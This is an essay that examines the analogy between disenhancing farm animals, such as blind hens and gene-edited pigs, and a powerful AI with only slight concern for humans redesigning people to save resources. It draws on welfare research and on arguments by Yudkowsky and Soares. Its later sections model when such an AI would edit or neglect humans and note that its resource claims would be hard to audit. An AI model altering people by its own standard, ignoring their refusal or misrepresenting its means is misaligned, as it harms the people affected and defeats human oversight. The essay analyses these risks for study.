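# Limits of the comparison between disenhanced livestock and humans redesigned by an AI

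## What does the comparison between farm animals and redesigned humans claim?

Farm animals suffer partly because their bodies and instincts are poorly suited to the places where people keep them. The usual remedy is to improve the places. Some ethicists have proposed altering the animals instead, by breeding or genetic engineering, so that they suffer less in the same barn or cage. Philosophers call this *disenhancement*, which means removing or reducing a capacity, such as sight or the unpleasantness of pain, so that a being fares better in given conditions. The standard example is a hen that hatches blind. Such hens exist, and researchers have studied their egg production and behavior.

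The proposal also serves as an analogy for what a very powerful artificial intelligence might do to people. Imagine an AI with many goals, including a slight concern for human welfare. If it judged welfare by its own measure, and if changing people were easier than giving them what they want, it might change them. The AI would then be in the poultry breeder's position, and humans in the hens'. Matt Jones (2026) gives a gentler version of this idea in the Gresham College lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, which compares two contented pet dogs with their wolf ancestors and asks whether AI might domesticate humans in a similar way. The blind hen is a clearer test than the dog because the breeder removes one identifiable capacity and offers the animal's own comfort as a reason.

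### The blind hens

The experiment that started the discussion was part of Ahmed Ali's graduate thesis at the University of British Columbia. He used a line of chickens with a mutation named *rc*, after the rods and cones of the retina. Birds with two copies of it are blind from hatching. *The effect of ’rc’ mutation on the performance of chickens* (Ali, 1983) compared blind and sighted birds at two flock sizes and with 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres of space per bird, testing each combination twice. Over two months, the blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs than the sighted ones. They also took about 44 g less feed per bird per day from the trough, a large reduction given that hens normally eat little more than 100 g, and gained about as much weight. They kept more of their feathers too, which in a flock usually means that other hens are pulling out fewer of them.

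Density and flock size affected the performance of blind hens less than that of sighted hens. This appeals to egg producers, but it also weakens the business case for giving blind hens more space, since they perform nearly as well when crowded.

Ali was more careful about the birds' comfort. The thesis work included white blood cell counts, levels of the stress hormone corticosterone and adrenal gland weights, but Ali wrote only of "circumstantial evidence" that the blind hens were under less stress. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) revisits the version Ali published with K. M. Cheng in 1985 and reports that the physiological measures showed no difference in stress. It adds that the blind birds bred poorly because blind males had trouble making contact with the hens. The evidence that blind hens lay more eggs looks stronger than the evidence that they are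 more comfortable. According to Poultry World's *Blind chickens lay more eggs* (2007), a researcher at the University of Guelph found that a second blind strain started laying earlier and laid more eggs.

Almost thirty years after Ali, Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, studied behaviour rather than output. They followed 20 blind and 20 sighted chicks for six weeks, tested them in isolation soon after hatching and again at about four weeks, and then observed them in their home pens. The blind chicks pecked less at their surroundings, gathered less closely and less often did what their companions were doing. They also pecked at the air, walked in circles and showed a behaviour known as star gazing. They weighed less than the sighted chicks from two weeks of age, but appeared less stressed when isolated. Collins and colleagues concluded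 that blindness probably compromised the birds' welfare.

The two studies examined different birds in different circumstances. Collins and colleagues studied chicks with a mutation called *beg* (for "blind enlarged globe"), whereas Ali studied laying hens with *rc*. Sandøe and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the chick experiment, suggest that the results may also conflict because Ali's sighted hens pecked one another so badly that the blind ones looked better off by comparison. In a follow-up they describe, nearly 30% of *beg* chicks died, compared with 4% of sighted chicks, which is a bad outcome on any definition of welfare. They attribute the deaths to difficulty learning to feed. Delaying the blindness may not help either. *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch*, which included birds that lost their sight while growing up, traced the abnormal behaviours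 to complete loss of vision, whether or not a bird had once been able to see.

Part of the disagreement, though, is about what to count as a harm or a benefit. Collins and colleagues list circle walking as abnormal, but *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026), a study of the *rc* strain, describes it as exploration, by which blind chicks quickly learned where their feed and water were. Blindness had no significant effect on weight in that study, so the feeding trouble may be partly specific to the *beg* strain. Calmness in isolation is just as hard to interpret. It spares a chick some distress, but it could also mean that company has come to matter less to the bird. Sandøe and colleagues think such a change in chickens' social nature is very implausible. They suspect that blind chickens still need company and that blindness keeps them from fully meeting that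 need.

Another difficulty is that altering an animal can unintentionally change how it responds to the tests used to judge its state. In the 2026 study, researchers tested fear by laying each bird on its back, holding it there for 15 seconds and timing how long it stayed down after release, since frightened chickens freeze for longer. The study used eight groups of 45 birds. Blind birds were harder to put into this state and generally came out of it sooner, although by ten weeks the blind females took as long to right themselves as sighted birds did. The results could mean that blind chickens are less afraid, but the *rc* mutation disrupts cGMP, a signalling molecule that brain cells also use, and this may weaken the freezing response directly, whatever the bird feels.

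Better experiments would settle only some of this, because people mean different things by welfare and the definition they choose largely determines the answer. In the adult birds that Sandøe and colleagues describe, sighted hens spent 21.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, and hens blind from hatching spent 8.2%. If welfare consists of feelings, the blind hen may have lost a pleasure. If it consists of satisfied preferences, she has lost nothing so long as she no longer wants to peck. If it consists of living out the nature of her kind, which the philosopher Bernard Rollin and others call an animal's *telos*, she may be worse off without ever missing anything. Rollin himself saw no objection to changing the telos if the animal would be happier.

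### Thompson's puzzle

Breeding blind birds is only one kind of disenhancement. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* (Schultz-Bergin, 2014) describes the general idea as changing the animals instead of their conditions, so that the same conditions cause them less suffering or none. The philosopher Paul Thompson, who named the practice, distinguished a "dumb down" approach from a "build up" approach. Dumbing down starts with the whole animal and disables some capacity through breeding, genetic engineering or tiny mechanical devices. Building up starts with cells and grows something that yields meat or eggs without ever having much of a mind. Most of the ethical debate concerns dumbing down.

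Blindness reduces hens' suffering indirectly, by preventing the behaviour that injures them. Other proposals target pain itself. Researchers have removed particular genes to produce mice that apparently still feel pain but do not find it unpleasant. When Schultz-Bergin wrote, nobody had tried this in chickens, pigs or cows, and failed attempts could cause a good deal of suffering.

The definition of "disenhancement" is disputed. Shriver (2021), in *The Welfarist Account of Disenhancement as Applied to Nonhuman Animals*, would define it by its effect on an animal's welfare. By that definition, a blind hen that lived better for being blind would be enhanced. The more common usage defines disenhancement by the capacity the animal loses, which has the advantage of leaving open whether the animal benefits.

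In 2008 Thompson described a puzzle. The arguments for disenhancing livestock are well formed and start from respectable premises, yet most people think the practice is wrong, and the arguments do not change their minds. Valerie Racine collects the main arguments in a commentary on *Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement*. A utilitarian who wants less suffering has an obvious reason to approve. Tom Regan's theory of animal rights protects any animal that is the "subject of a life", but an animal engineered to lack consciousness would not be one, so the theory would not protect it. Rollin's rule for genetic engineering forbids only changes that leave animals more likely to suffer. Opponents have replied that disenhancement violates the dignity of animals or the integrity of species. Thompson thought such replies tended to rest on fallacies or assume their own conclusions.

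He suggested looking at the people doing the altering. He wrote that the project shows "the vices of pride, or arrogance, of coldness, and of calculating venality". He compared it to giving assembly-line workers an aspirin instead of better working conditions, so this discussion included a comparison with human beings from early on.

John Webster, a specialist in animal welfare, used blind hens to argue that welfare cannot be all that matters. Sandøe and colleagues reconstruct his argument roughly as follows. If only welfare matters, then any change that makes hens better off is an improvement on current practice. Breeding blind hens makes hens better off, but it is not an improvement, so something besides welfare must matter. They use the evidence about blind chicks to dispute the premise that hens would be better off. Against the premise that breeding blind hens is not an improvement, they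 object that widespread disapproval cannot by itself show that the disapproval is correct. They add that a practice can be better than today's cages without being the right thing to do. Someone who cares only about welfare can still oppose blind hens on the ground that adopting them would delay the search for a better system.

The puzzle remains, because the problems with blind chicks concern particular mutations, and it is easy to imagine an alteration that works. Sandøe and colleagues hold that the burden of argument would then fall on whoever objects, provided that commercial farming will continue and nothing better is on the way. Shriver and McConnachie (2018), in *Genetically modifying livestock for improved welfare*, likewise defend gene editing as better than the status quo but concede that other reforms might be better still.

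### From hens to humans

In the AI version of the story, the AI has a *weak human-welfare term*, meaning that it gives human welfare some weight, but too little to outweigh its other goals when they conflict. It judges how well humans are doing by the *AI's own standard*, meaning its own measure rather than the one those humans would use.

Suppose an AI scores human welfare by how seldom people are distressed. It can raise the score by supplying what distressed people lack, or by altering people so that the lack no longer distresses them. If both methods produce the same score, the AI will favour the one that uses less land, energy or matter, because it places little weight on human welfare and will give up few resources for it. The AI need not be malicious or ignorant to do this. It may know exactly what people would ask for and still have goals that give that knowledge no weight.

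Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone, discuss a related case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI cares a little about "free people getting what they want". The AI has millions or even billions of other concerns, and devotes perhaps a millionth or a billionth of all resources to this one. They do not find this reassuring, because an AI that preferred to preserve humans, they write, "probably would have some edits it wants to make to those humans".

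Yudkowsky and Soares compare redesigned humans to wild creatures. Even people who want to preserve nature might, given the power, edit the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive, because they also want other things. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preference about humans to mix with its other preferences in the same way and come out distorted. People would edit a malarial mosquito to protect children, not to make the mosquito comfortable. The hen comparison requires no such distortion, only that changing the being is easier than changing its surroundings. An AI might redesign people by either route, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

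Yudkowsky and Soares offer the edited humans as one of several illustrations of what an AI with slight concern for humans might do. It might also hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or let people grow and change while steering the change towards its own odd tastes. They think even this much concern is unlikely, and in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* they argue that an AI built in a race to superintelligence is unlikely to care about humans even a small amount. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks slight concern is more likely than Soares does. The comparison with livestock is about what an AI would do if it gave human welfare a little weight, so someone can find it persuasive while doubting that any AI will.

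The parts of the two cases correspond as follows.

| | Disenhanced livestock | Redesigned humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Who modifies** | Breeders and genetic engineers, and the companies that pay them | A powerful AI with a weak human-welfare term |
| **Whom they modify** | Hens, pigs, cattle | Humans: people now alive, or those born later |
| **Method** | Selective breeding, removal of genes, perhaps one day tiny devices in the nervous system | Whatever the AI can devise, from changes to genes or brains to steering how people develop |
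| **Conditions** | Cages and large flocks, which producers treat as given | Whatever space and resources the AI's other goals leave over |
| **Measure of welfare** | Feather cover, stress hormones, behaviour, as chosen by people | The AI's own standard |

The two cases differ most in the row on conditions. Commercial hens live under *fixed conditions*, meaning surroundings that the people in charge treat as unchangeable, so only the animal is left to adjust. Producers can cite competitors and thin margins when they say they cannot change the cage. An AI, by contrast, chooses whether its surplus goes to people or to its other goals.

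### Forecast and verdict

People can draw two conclusions from the comparison. One is a *forecast* that an AI giving little weight to human welfare would redesign humans, much as a breeder might redesign hens. The other is a *verdict* that redesigning humans would be wrong, or bad for them, just as breeding hens to be blind is. A person can accept either conclusion without the other. Someone who sees no harm in breeding blind hens may still expect an AI to redesign people, and someone horrified by that prospect may be confident that it will never happen.

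Blind hens are the most discussed example of disenhancement for welfare, but they give the forecast little support, because a forecast is best supported by things that have happened. Sandøe and colleagues noted that three decades after Ali suggested blind chickens might have commercial value, no commercial breeder had taken up the idea. Breeders have changed chickens greatly, but for fast growth and not for the birds' comfort. The lack of real cases doesn't weaken the verdict, which can rest on an imaginary hen as well as a real one. But the verdict needs an account of what is wrong with breeding the blind hen, and Thompson's puzzle is that good accounts are hard to find.

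Listing differences between hens and humans will not settle either matter. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the hens are the source of the analogy and the humans its target, and there is no acceptable rule for measuring the argument's strength by adding up similarities and subtracting differences. Many differences are irrelevant, such as humans' lack of feathers, which gives no reason to think an AI would be less likely to alter them.

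The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Paul Bartha's test for analogies. To apply it, one first states how the known features of the source case are connected to the conclusion, then checks whether the target case lacks anything that connection depends on. A difference between the cases weakens the analogy only if it bears on the reason for drawing the conclusion.

The forecast depends on a causal connection. A breeder has a motive to breed blind hens because better housing is expensive, a mutation is cheap, and the benefits show up on the measures the breeder watches. A difference counts against the forecast if it breaks one of these links, for example if an AI could provide good conditions with so few resources that it would save nothing by altering anyone. The verdict depends on a moral reason, which determines which differences matter. If breeding blind hens is wrong because of the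 arrogance and coldness it displays in people, it matters whether an AI has a character that could display them. The AI's character is irrelevant if the practice is wrong because the bird goes without something good.

How much a broken link matters also depends on how much the forecast claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes analogies meant to make a conclusion probable from those meant only to show that it deserves to be taken seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares use their edited humans in the second way, so a critic would need to find a difference between the two cases that nearly rules out redesign. A smaller difference would defeat the stronger claim that redesign is the *likely* result of a weak human-welfare term.

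The moral argument can also go from humans to animals. *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* draws on parallels with human disenhancement to argue against altering animals. This direction makes sense because most people are presumably surer that it would be wrong to breed blind children for life in a crowded orphanage than that it is wrong to breed blind hens. An argument from hens to humans starts from the less certain judgment, so it can hardly make anyone surer about the children. It is still useful because a hen cannot speak, consent or hold legal rights. Any objection to altering her that survives scrutiny therefore does not depend on any of these, and it would also apply to humans whose refusal an AI had chosen to ignore.

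## Does it matter that nothing forces the AI to keep conditions fixed?

Most people who defend altering farm animals would prefer that the animals be kept in better conditions, or not farmed at all. They make the *second-best argument*: altering the animals is right because better conditions will come slowly, if at all, while billions of animals live and die in the present ones.

An AI with enough power to redesign humanity would have trouble making the same argument, because it could improve people's conditions instead. This badly weakens its excuse for redesigning them, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI would leave people alone, because an AI can have a reason to use fewer resources on people even when nothing forces it to.

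### The second-best argument

Shriver and McConnachie start from the number of animals affected. Tens of billions of birds and mammals spend at least part of their lives in intensive confinement, where crowding or lack of space severely restricts what they can do. Even a little suffering per animal adds up to an enormous total. If only consequences matter, editing the animals improves on the status quo as long as they suffer less and the change doesn't cause other losses large enough to cancel the gain.

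Shriver and McConnachie think gene editing can reduce livestock suffering. Researchers have already produced cattle without horns, which would spare calves painful horn removal, and cattle that are more resistant to mastitis and tuberculosis. A more speculative proposal is to create animals whose capacity for pain people could switch off when the animals did not need it. Shriver and McConnachie doubt that such animals would also lose their pleasures, because people born unable to feel pain have no difficulty feeling pleasure.

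Animal rights are a harder test, because Tom Regan held that raising animals for food violates their rights however comfortable they are. But he also proposed the Worse-Off Principle for cases in which every option violates someone's rights. Under it, people should spare the group containing those who would otherwise end up worst off. Farmers kill edited and unedited animals alike, but the unedited ones suffer more before they die, so if one group must be farmed, the principle favours farming the edited ones.

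That is a weak endorsement, since the principle applies only where no better option exists, and Shriver and McConnachie themselves think a shift to plant-based food or laboratory-grown meat would be better for animals and the environment. They still want research on editing to continue, because nobody knows whether those alternatives will succeed. Laboratories are also already editing livestock for human purposes, and Shriver and McConnachie want that work to take animal welfare into account. They don't think a general return to grazing is plausible while the population and its appetite for meat keep growing.

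Shriver and McConnachie also consider that healthier animals might end up in tighter quarters. Heavy use of antibiotics presumably had this effect, since it made crowding less risky. They answer that large food companies have been promising better housing, and that a public used to such promises would not easily let the companies drop them. Others worry that editing would be a stopgap that delays real reform. Shriver and McConnachie call this speculative and suggest that getting people to think about welfare might just as well lead to further reform.

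These answers are in some tension with the argument they are meant to defend. The case for editing depends on housing reform being slow, while the reply about crowding depends on public pressure being strong enough to stop producers from exploiting healthier animals. Both could be true if the public can prevent conditions from getting worse but cannot make them much better, so the second-best argument rests on this rather specific political prediction.

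### Better than what?

In *For their own good?*, Monsó and Hintze accept that disenhanced animals would be better off than farm animals are now. But they object that disenhancement looks good only if there is no alternative besides the status quo, and they call it defeatist to take the conditions as given and fit the animal to them.

Monsó and Hintze imagine a pig named Wilbur to show what the comparison leaves out. Genetic engineers altered him as an embryo so that he never has an unpleasant feeling, although he can still detect injuries and learn to avoid them. Monsó and Hintze argue that he would lose much more than misery. He could not grieve for a companion or make up after a quarrel, and he might stop helping others. In one experiment they describe, rats on anti-anxiety drugs were far less likely to free a trapped rat, although they would still open a restrainer to get chocolate. Wilbur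 might also never become absorbed in a difficult task, because a task is only a challenge if it can frustrate or worry him.

Some of this is speculative, as Monsó and Hintze say about absorption, and real edits would remove far less than Wilbur has lost. But the structure of the objection is sound. Most farmed pigs today have little chance to enjoy any of these goods, so Wilbur is no worse off than they are, but he is worse off than he could have been on a better farm.

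Wilbur also would not protest. Farm animals sometimes resist handling, attack people or escape, and Monsó and Hintze regard this as a way of making demands. A completely docile herd gives its keepers less reason to change anything. Monsó and Hintze add that disenhancement would make intensive farming more palatable to the public. Katrien Devolder, an ethicist at Oxford, made a similar point in comments published by the Science Media Centre. She said that editing livestock can look good for both animals and humans while helping to keep factory farms going.

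In *Genome Editing for Farm Animal Welfare in a Non-Ideal World*, Hiekel and Ach (2025) also expect editing to perpetuate industrial farming, but they don't reject every edit. They borrow the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between *ideal theory*, which describes what people should do in favourable circumstances, and *non-ideal theory*, which describes how to move towards that ideal from much worse ones. Their ideal is that people give equal weight to equal interests, whatever the species. Because this is a long way off (world meat production grew by 51% between 2001 and 2021), they look for steps that people might take now.

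Such a step must be politically possible, likely to bring society closer to the ideal, and morally tolerable, meaning that people can have good reason to accept it for now while still thinking it wrong.

The case for featherless chickens is weak because, although they cope better with heat, they are more vulnerable to cold, rain, sunlight and injury. The case for disease resistance is stronger, partly because animals would still benefit from it if farms improved. Editing cattle to be hornless is better than dehorning them painfully, assuming that farmers cannot avoid dehorning and that a cow is no worse off without horns. Hiekel and Ach are more doubtful about edits against boar taint, the unpleasant smell of some meat from uncastrated male pigs. One such edit produces pigs that are genetically male but have female bodies, and nobody knows how this affects their welfare. Farmers could manage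 male pigs differently instead, or at least anaesthetise piglets before castrating them.

On this view, even a good edit is justified only temporarily, as a step towards farming that no longer kills animals. The people responsible must seriously intend to achieve that reform in the long run for the edit to be justified at all.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Genome editing and farmed animal breeding* (2021) proposes that breeders should not enhance traits in animals "merely so that they may better endure conditions of poor welfare", nor reduce animals' capacity to enjoy life. John Dupré, who chaired the working group, gives the example of pigs so crowded and bored that they chew one another's tails. Breeders should not respond by producing pigs without tails, or pigs too docile to mind being bored.

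The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no reason in principle to prefer changing an animal's surroundings to changing the animal, or the reverse. It asks whether an edit would help an animal live a better life in good conditions or would only prevent or disguise the effects of bad ones. This is more useful than asking whether the edit reduces suffering, since both kinds of edit can do that. Resistance to a virus would be worth having even on the best farm, while indifference to boredom would be worth having only on a bad one. The same question applies to people. Protection from an inherited disease would be good even for someone with plenty of everything, but losing the wish for open space would help only someone who won't get any.

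### What breeders are editing now

The livestock edits closest to market mostly pass this test. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an edit that protects pigs from porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS), which causes reproductive failure in breeding herds and breathing trouble in young pigs. The virus infects certain immune cells with the help of a protein called CD163. The edit deletes only the part of the protein that the virus needs, so the virus can still enter the cell but cannot release its genes there.

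In *CRISPR mediated PRRS resistant pigs*, Khan, Korai and colleagues (2026) report that pigs with two edited copies of the gene resisted all but one of the strains in the approval trials. The FDA considered that strain a low risk because it was not circulating at appreciable levels in American herds. But most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments, with little yet from commercial farms.

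*Gene edited meat 'on dinner plates soon'* (The Ecologist, 2026) reports that the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh is the only organisation in Britain editing farm animals. Roslin counted 925 chicks, 46 sheep and 70 pigs born in its care with genetic alterations in 2025. It works with the breeding company Genus on disease-resistant pigs and with Cobb-Vantress on chickens that resist bird flu. Work on hornless cattle is also fairly advanced elsewhere, but a researcher discovered, more or less by chance, that some of the edited animals carried antibiotic-resistant material from the laboratory.

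England had not authorised the sale of gene-edited farm animals when The Ecologist's article appeared, and its rules are unsettled. In October, *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported that a judge had ruled against ministers in a legal challenge, which would return to court in November. According to *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?* (Morrison, 2026), a new agreement with the European Union lets England keep its own rules until 2028, with no certainty after that.

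A pig that never catches PRRS is better off in any barn, but Khan and colleagues warn that producers might treat resistance as a substitute for good husbandry and cut back on space, ventilation or housing quality. Friends of the Earth has raised the same concern about hornless cattle. Penny Hawkins of the RSPCA, the British animal welfare charity, told The Ecologist that she feared people would see gene editing as the answer to all sorts of housing and husbandry problems.

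In response to a related fear that companies will use editing to make animals grow too fast, Craig Lewis, a director at Genus's pig-breeding division, said farmers have no reason to want faster growth if it makes the animals lame. This is reasonable, because a lame pig costs its owner money, but it doesn't answer the worry about crowding. Disease is part of what makes crowding expensive, so crowding may become profitable for a farmer whose pigs resist disease. Nobody has shown that this happens with edited animals, since hardly any have lived on commercial farms, but the antibiotic precedent makes it plausible.

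None of these projects tries to make animals content with miserable conditions, so they are weak evidence that people will do so, and even weaker evidence that an AI would. They do show that people use gene editing to address problems partly caused by animals' living conditions.

### An AI without a barn to blame

Hiekel and Ach distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, from soft ones, such as customs and economic conditions, which people can change. Cages are a soft constraint. An egg producer that tries to get rid of them alone may go bankrupt, but producers, shoppers and legislators could get rid of them together. An AI in full control of the relevant resources could make such a change alone without that risk.

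The AI would be more like a landlord who can afford to heat a building, turns the heating off to save money, and then offers the tenants a drug that stops them from feeling cold. The tenants may well be more comfortable with the drug, but the landlord can't justify it by pointing to the cold, because the landlord caused it.

A defender of farming might reply that this is unfair to farmers, or too lenient on everyone else, because rich countries could pay for better barns and choose not to. If so, the difference between the two cases depends on who claims they can't change the conditions. An individual farmer has a fairly good excuse, but a whole society has a much weaker one, and its position is fairly close to the AI's. When Monsó and Hintze say that people should change the environment and not the animals, they are addressing society, or at least the researchers and funders who decide what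 to develop.

The AI's conduct looks morally worse than the farmer's because nothing forces the AI to keep conditions fixed. But this freedom doesn't necessarily make redesign less likely, because the AI may still want to alter people even if it could give them good conditions instead.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an unedited person needs 100 units of resources to reach a welfare score of 10 by the AI's own standard, while an edited person needs only 2. Scores rise in proportion to resources, and editing uses none.

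In a barn that provides a fixed 2 units per person, editing raises a person's score from 0.2 to 10, a fiftyfold increase. This illustrates the second-best argument, because editing is the only way to raise the score there.

Now suppose that the AI can provide as much as it likes and intends to bring ten people up to a score of 10 whether or not it edits them. This takes 1,000 units without editing and 20 with it. Editing no longer improves anyone's score, so the AI can't use the breeder's excuse, but it still has an incentive to edit because that saves 980 units for its other goals.

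Whether it acts on the incentive depends on what else it values. Let *v* be what one unit is worth to its other goals. Let *p* be the loss it counts for each person it edits, in the same currency. Editing one person frees 98 units, worth 98*v*, and costs *p*, so the AI edits whenever

*p* < 98*v*.

The number of people makes no difference because it multiplies both sides equally. If *p* is zero, the AI edits people as long as a unit is worth anything to it.

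This bears on the hope that a very rich AI would be generous because generosity would use so little of its resources. Abundance will lower *v* if the AI's other goals have diminishing returns, as a tenth sandwich matters less than the first. But an AI that wants to build as many of something as possible may value its trillionth unit as much as its first. Even when abundance lowers *v*, it does not create *p*. An AI that sees no loss in editing people will do it even to save a tiny amount, though if *v* is very low, a slight reluctance to edit people would be enough to stop it.

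The figure of 98*v* assumes that the AI will bring everyone up to a score of 10 however many units that takes, which is a lot to expect of an AI with a weak human-welfare term. Suppose each point of a person's welfare, up to 10, is worth *w* to the AI. Giving an unedited person ten points takes 100 units, which is worthwhile for the AI only if *w* is more than 10*v*. Giving an edited person ten points takes 2 units, which can be worthwhile once *w* is more than 0.2*v*.

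| Value to the AI of a point of welfare | What it gives an unedited person | When it edits |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.2*v* | Nothing | Never |
| Between 0.2*v* and 10*v* | Nothing | When *p* is less than 10*w* − 2*v* |
| More than 10*v* | 100 units | When *p* is less than 98*v* |

The middle row most naturally describes an AI that cares about people only weakly. It would leave unedited people with nothing but use resources to keep edited people content. If it values a point of welfare exactly as much as a unit of resources, for instance, it edits whenever *p* is less than 8*v*. A little more concern for human welfare could therefore lead an AI to redesign people it would otherwise have neglected.

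Only the low value the AI places on people keeps their conditions poor, so using the second-best argument to defend editing them repeats the landlord's excuse. The argument seems to apply because editing takes people from 0 to 10 on the AI's own standard, and the alternative really is worse.

These numbers do not reflect Monsó and Hintze's objection. If the AI's standard does not include grief, an edited person who can no longer grieve scores 10, the same as an unedited person who can. The loss would affect the AI's decision only if the AI adopted a better measure of welfare or counted the loss as part of *p*.

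A penalty also differs from a rule, because a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty. If the AI found a use for resources that made *v* a hundred times larger, a value of *p* that had protected people for centuries might stop protecting them. A rule never to edit anyone without their agreement would apply however large the gain, although much would then depend on what counts as agreement. The Nuffield Council's standard for breeders has the form of a rule. Shriver and McConnachie's consequentialist argument weighs gains against losses, so it works more like a penalty.

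However, a rule against editing people would not be enough. An AI in the middle row that obeyed it would leave people unaltered and give them nothing. They would also need the AI to value their welfare more, or a second rule requiring it to provide for them.

### Could rivals or a small budget bring the barn back?

Competition might prevent an AI from improving conditions. Suppose an AI spends 100 units of resources on each person in its care while its rivals spend 2. It will tend to grow more slowly than they do and may eventually lose out. It could then argue, as egg producers do about cage-free housing, that it would like to provide better conditions but can't do so and stay competitive. If this were true, much of the second-best excuse would apply to the AI after all.

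Competition is an imperfect substitute for the egg market, though, because a producer under pressure still needs hens to lay eggs, while an advanced AI may not need people for anything. If it doesn't, the pressure that cuts its spending from 100 units to 2 would go on to cut it to nothing. In the table, competition raises *v*, which can move an AI from the bottom row to the middle one and then to the top. Moderate competition makes redesign more likely, while fierce competition makes neglect more likely and may also eliminate the AIs that care about people.

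The AIs might also agree to stop undercutting one another. A welfare law does this for farmers, since a producer who must provide more space loses less if every competitor must too. Very capable AIs would have good reason to look for such agreements, because fighting over resources wastes them. It is unclear how early they could make agreements that held, and a lot of competition might happen first. If they could easily agree to provide for people and did not bother, they would be like the rich society that won't pay for better barns.

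Competition might also end, with a winner or a settlement. Hiekel and Ach's condition for temporary measures then seems fair to apply. An AI that edited people to get them through a hard period would have to intend to improve their conditions afterwards, and presumably to offer to reverse the edits. Wilbur shows why this could fail. People who had lost the capacity to mind their conditions would not press for better ones once the hard period ended.

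A small budget could fix conditions as a barn does, even if the AI has no rivals. If ten people have 20 units between them and can get no more, each person scores 0.2 unedited and 10 edited. Editing saves the AI nothing, because the 20 units go to people either way. Its motive would be to raise their welfare, and it would edit whenever *p* was less than 9.8*w*.

The size of such a budget depends on what it is a share of. A billionth of the Sun's output, the smaller of Yudkowsky and Soares's two fractions, is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and very roughly 20,000 times as much energy as humanity uses now. People could live well on that without being edited. But a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, divided among eight billion people, is about 20 watts each, and a human body needs around 100 watts to stay alive. The comparison with livestock in a barn is therefore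 more realistic for an AI still confined to the Earth than for one that can use the resources of the whole solar system.

The verdict depends partly on who set the budget. If the AI's designers or a treaty among AIs fixed it, and the AI cannot exceed it, then the AI is in much the same position as a farmer with thin margins. If the AI chose 20 units when it could have chosen 1,000, the budget just reflects its own priorities. People might find it hard to tell which was true, because auditing an AI that claimed to have only 20 units to spare would be much harder than checking an egg producer's accounts.

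## Does it matter why the modifier acts?

An audit could show how much an AI is able to give people, but not why it wants to alter them. The comparison with livestock treats three kinds of modifier as one. Producers breed hens for more eggs or meat. Reformers such as Shriver and McConnachie would edit animals to spare them pain. The AI in the comparison cares a little about humans and much more about other things. The difference between producers and reformers is hard to see in the case of blind hens, because the hens were expected to lay more eggs and suffer less stress, so both groups could want them.

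The modifier's motive matters more for predicting which changes it will make than for judging whether they are acceptable. Motive largely determines the changes, but some of the better objections to redesigning people apply even when the modifier means well.

### Breeding for output

The modern broiler, a chicken raised for meat, goes back to a 1945 competition called the "Chicken of Tomorrow", whose winning lines went into the first commercial hybrids. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, broilers took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now take five or six. At five weeks, breast muscle makes up nearly 18% of a modern bird's body, compared with about 9% in a line left unselected since the 1950s. Another review, *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, gives 42-day weights of about 2.67 kg for a commercial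 broiler of 2001 and about 0.54 kg for a line representing the birds of 1957.

In broilers, bone growth has not kept up with muscle growth. *The Impacts of Climate Change Mitigation Strategies on Animal Welfare* reports that by about six weeks of age, 26% to 30% of broilers have gait defects severe enough to impair walking, and that birds this lame are probably in pain. Riber and Wurtz's (2024) review, *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*, found that faster-growing chickens had more leg, skin and cardiovascular disorders than slower-growing ones, coped worse with heat and died more often. Not every bird has all of these problems, and the cardiovascular review warns against concluding that rapid growth inevitably causes circulatory failure.

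Breeders have also raised the number of eggs a hen lays in a year, from perhaps a dozen in the red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, to around 300 in a commercial hen. Some of the calcium for the shells comes from the hen's bones, and broken breastbones are common in laying flocks.

Producers wanted cheap meat, not lame birds, but a bird that limps through the last week of its six-week life usually still reaches the slaughterhouse. Avoiding lameness costs money. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a slower-growing bird, bred for better welfare, would need 56 days and 27% more feed energy to reach slaughter weight. Craig Lewis may be right that pig farmers gain nothing from lame animals, but the broiler industry has tolerated considerable lameness for decades.

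Breeding left broilers worse off in the same barns, and nobody presented the changes as disenhancement for the birds' welfare. The broiler case therefore supports a different forecast from the blind hen case: whoever wants a product from a creature and controls its breeding will tend to change the creature to suit the product.

### Would usefulness protect people?

Yudkowsky and Soares use chickens to make this point in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of their book's online material. They argue against the hope that an AI would keep humans around because humans supply something it values. For example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI that valued simplicity would love humans because they are so good at simplifying. Elon Musk's company xAI has hoped for something similar from an AI that cares about truth and curiosity.

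To show what is wrong with this, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are roughly symmetrical, and they make many car wheels. But an AI could arrange the same atoms into far more symmetrical things, so it would have no reason to settle for humans. Even if its idea of symmetry were so peculiar that only humans would do, it could still clone the most symmetrical person alive or engineer better ones. It would probably keep them in whatever storage used the fewest resources, because letting them run around freely would leave less for making more humans.

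Chickens illustrate the last two steps. People have no cheaper way to make eggs than to have hens lay them. This dependence gave farmers a reason to breed faster layers and house them cheaply. It has not kept hens as they were a thousand years ago or given them a pleasant life. Beef illustrates the first step, since several companies are trying to make it without cows. If they succeed, most cows will lose what little protection they get from being needed.

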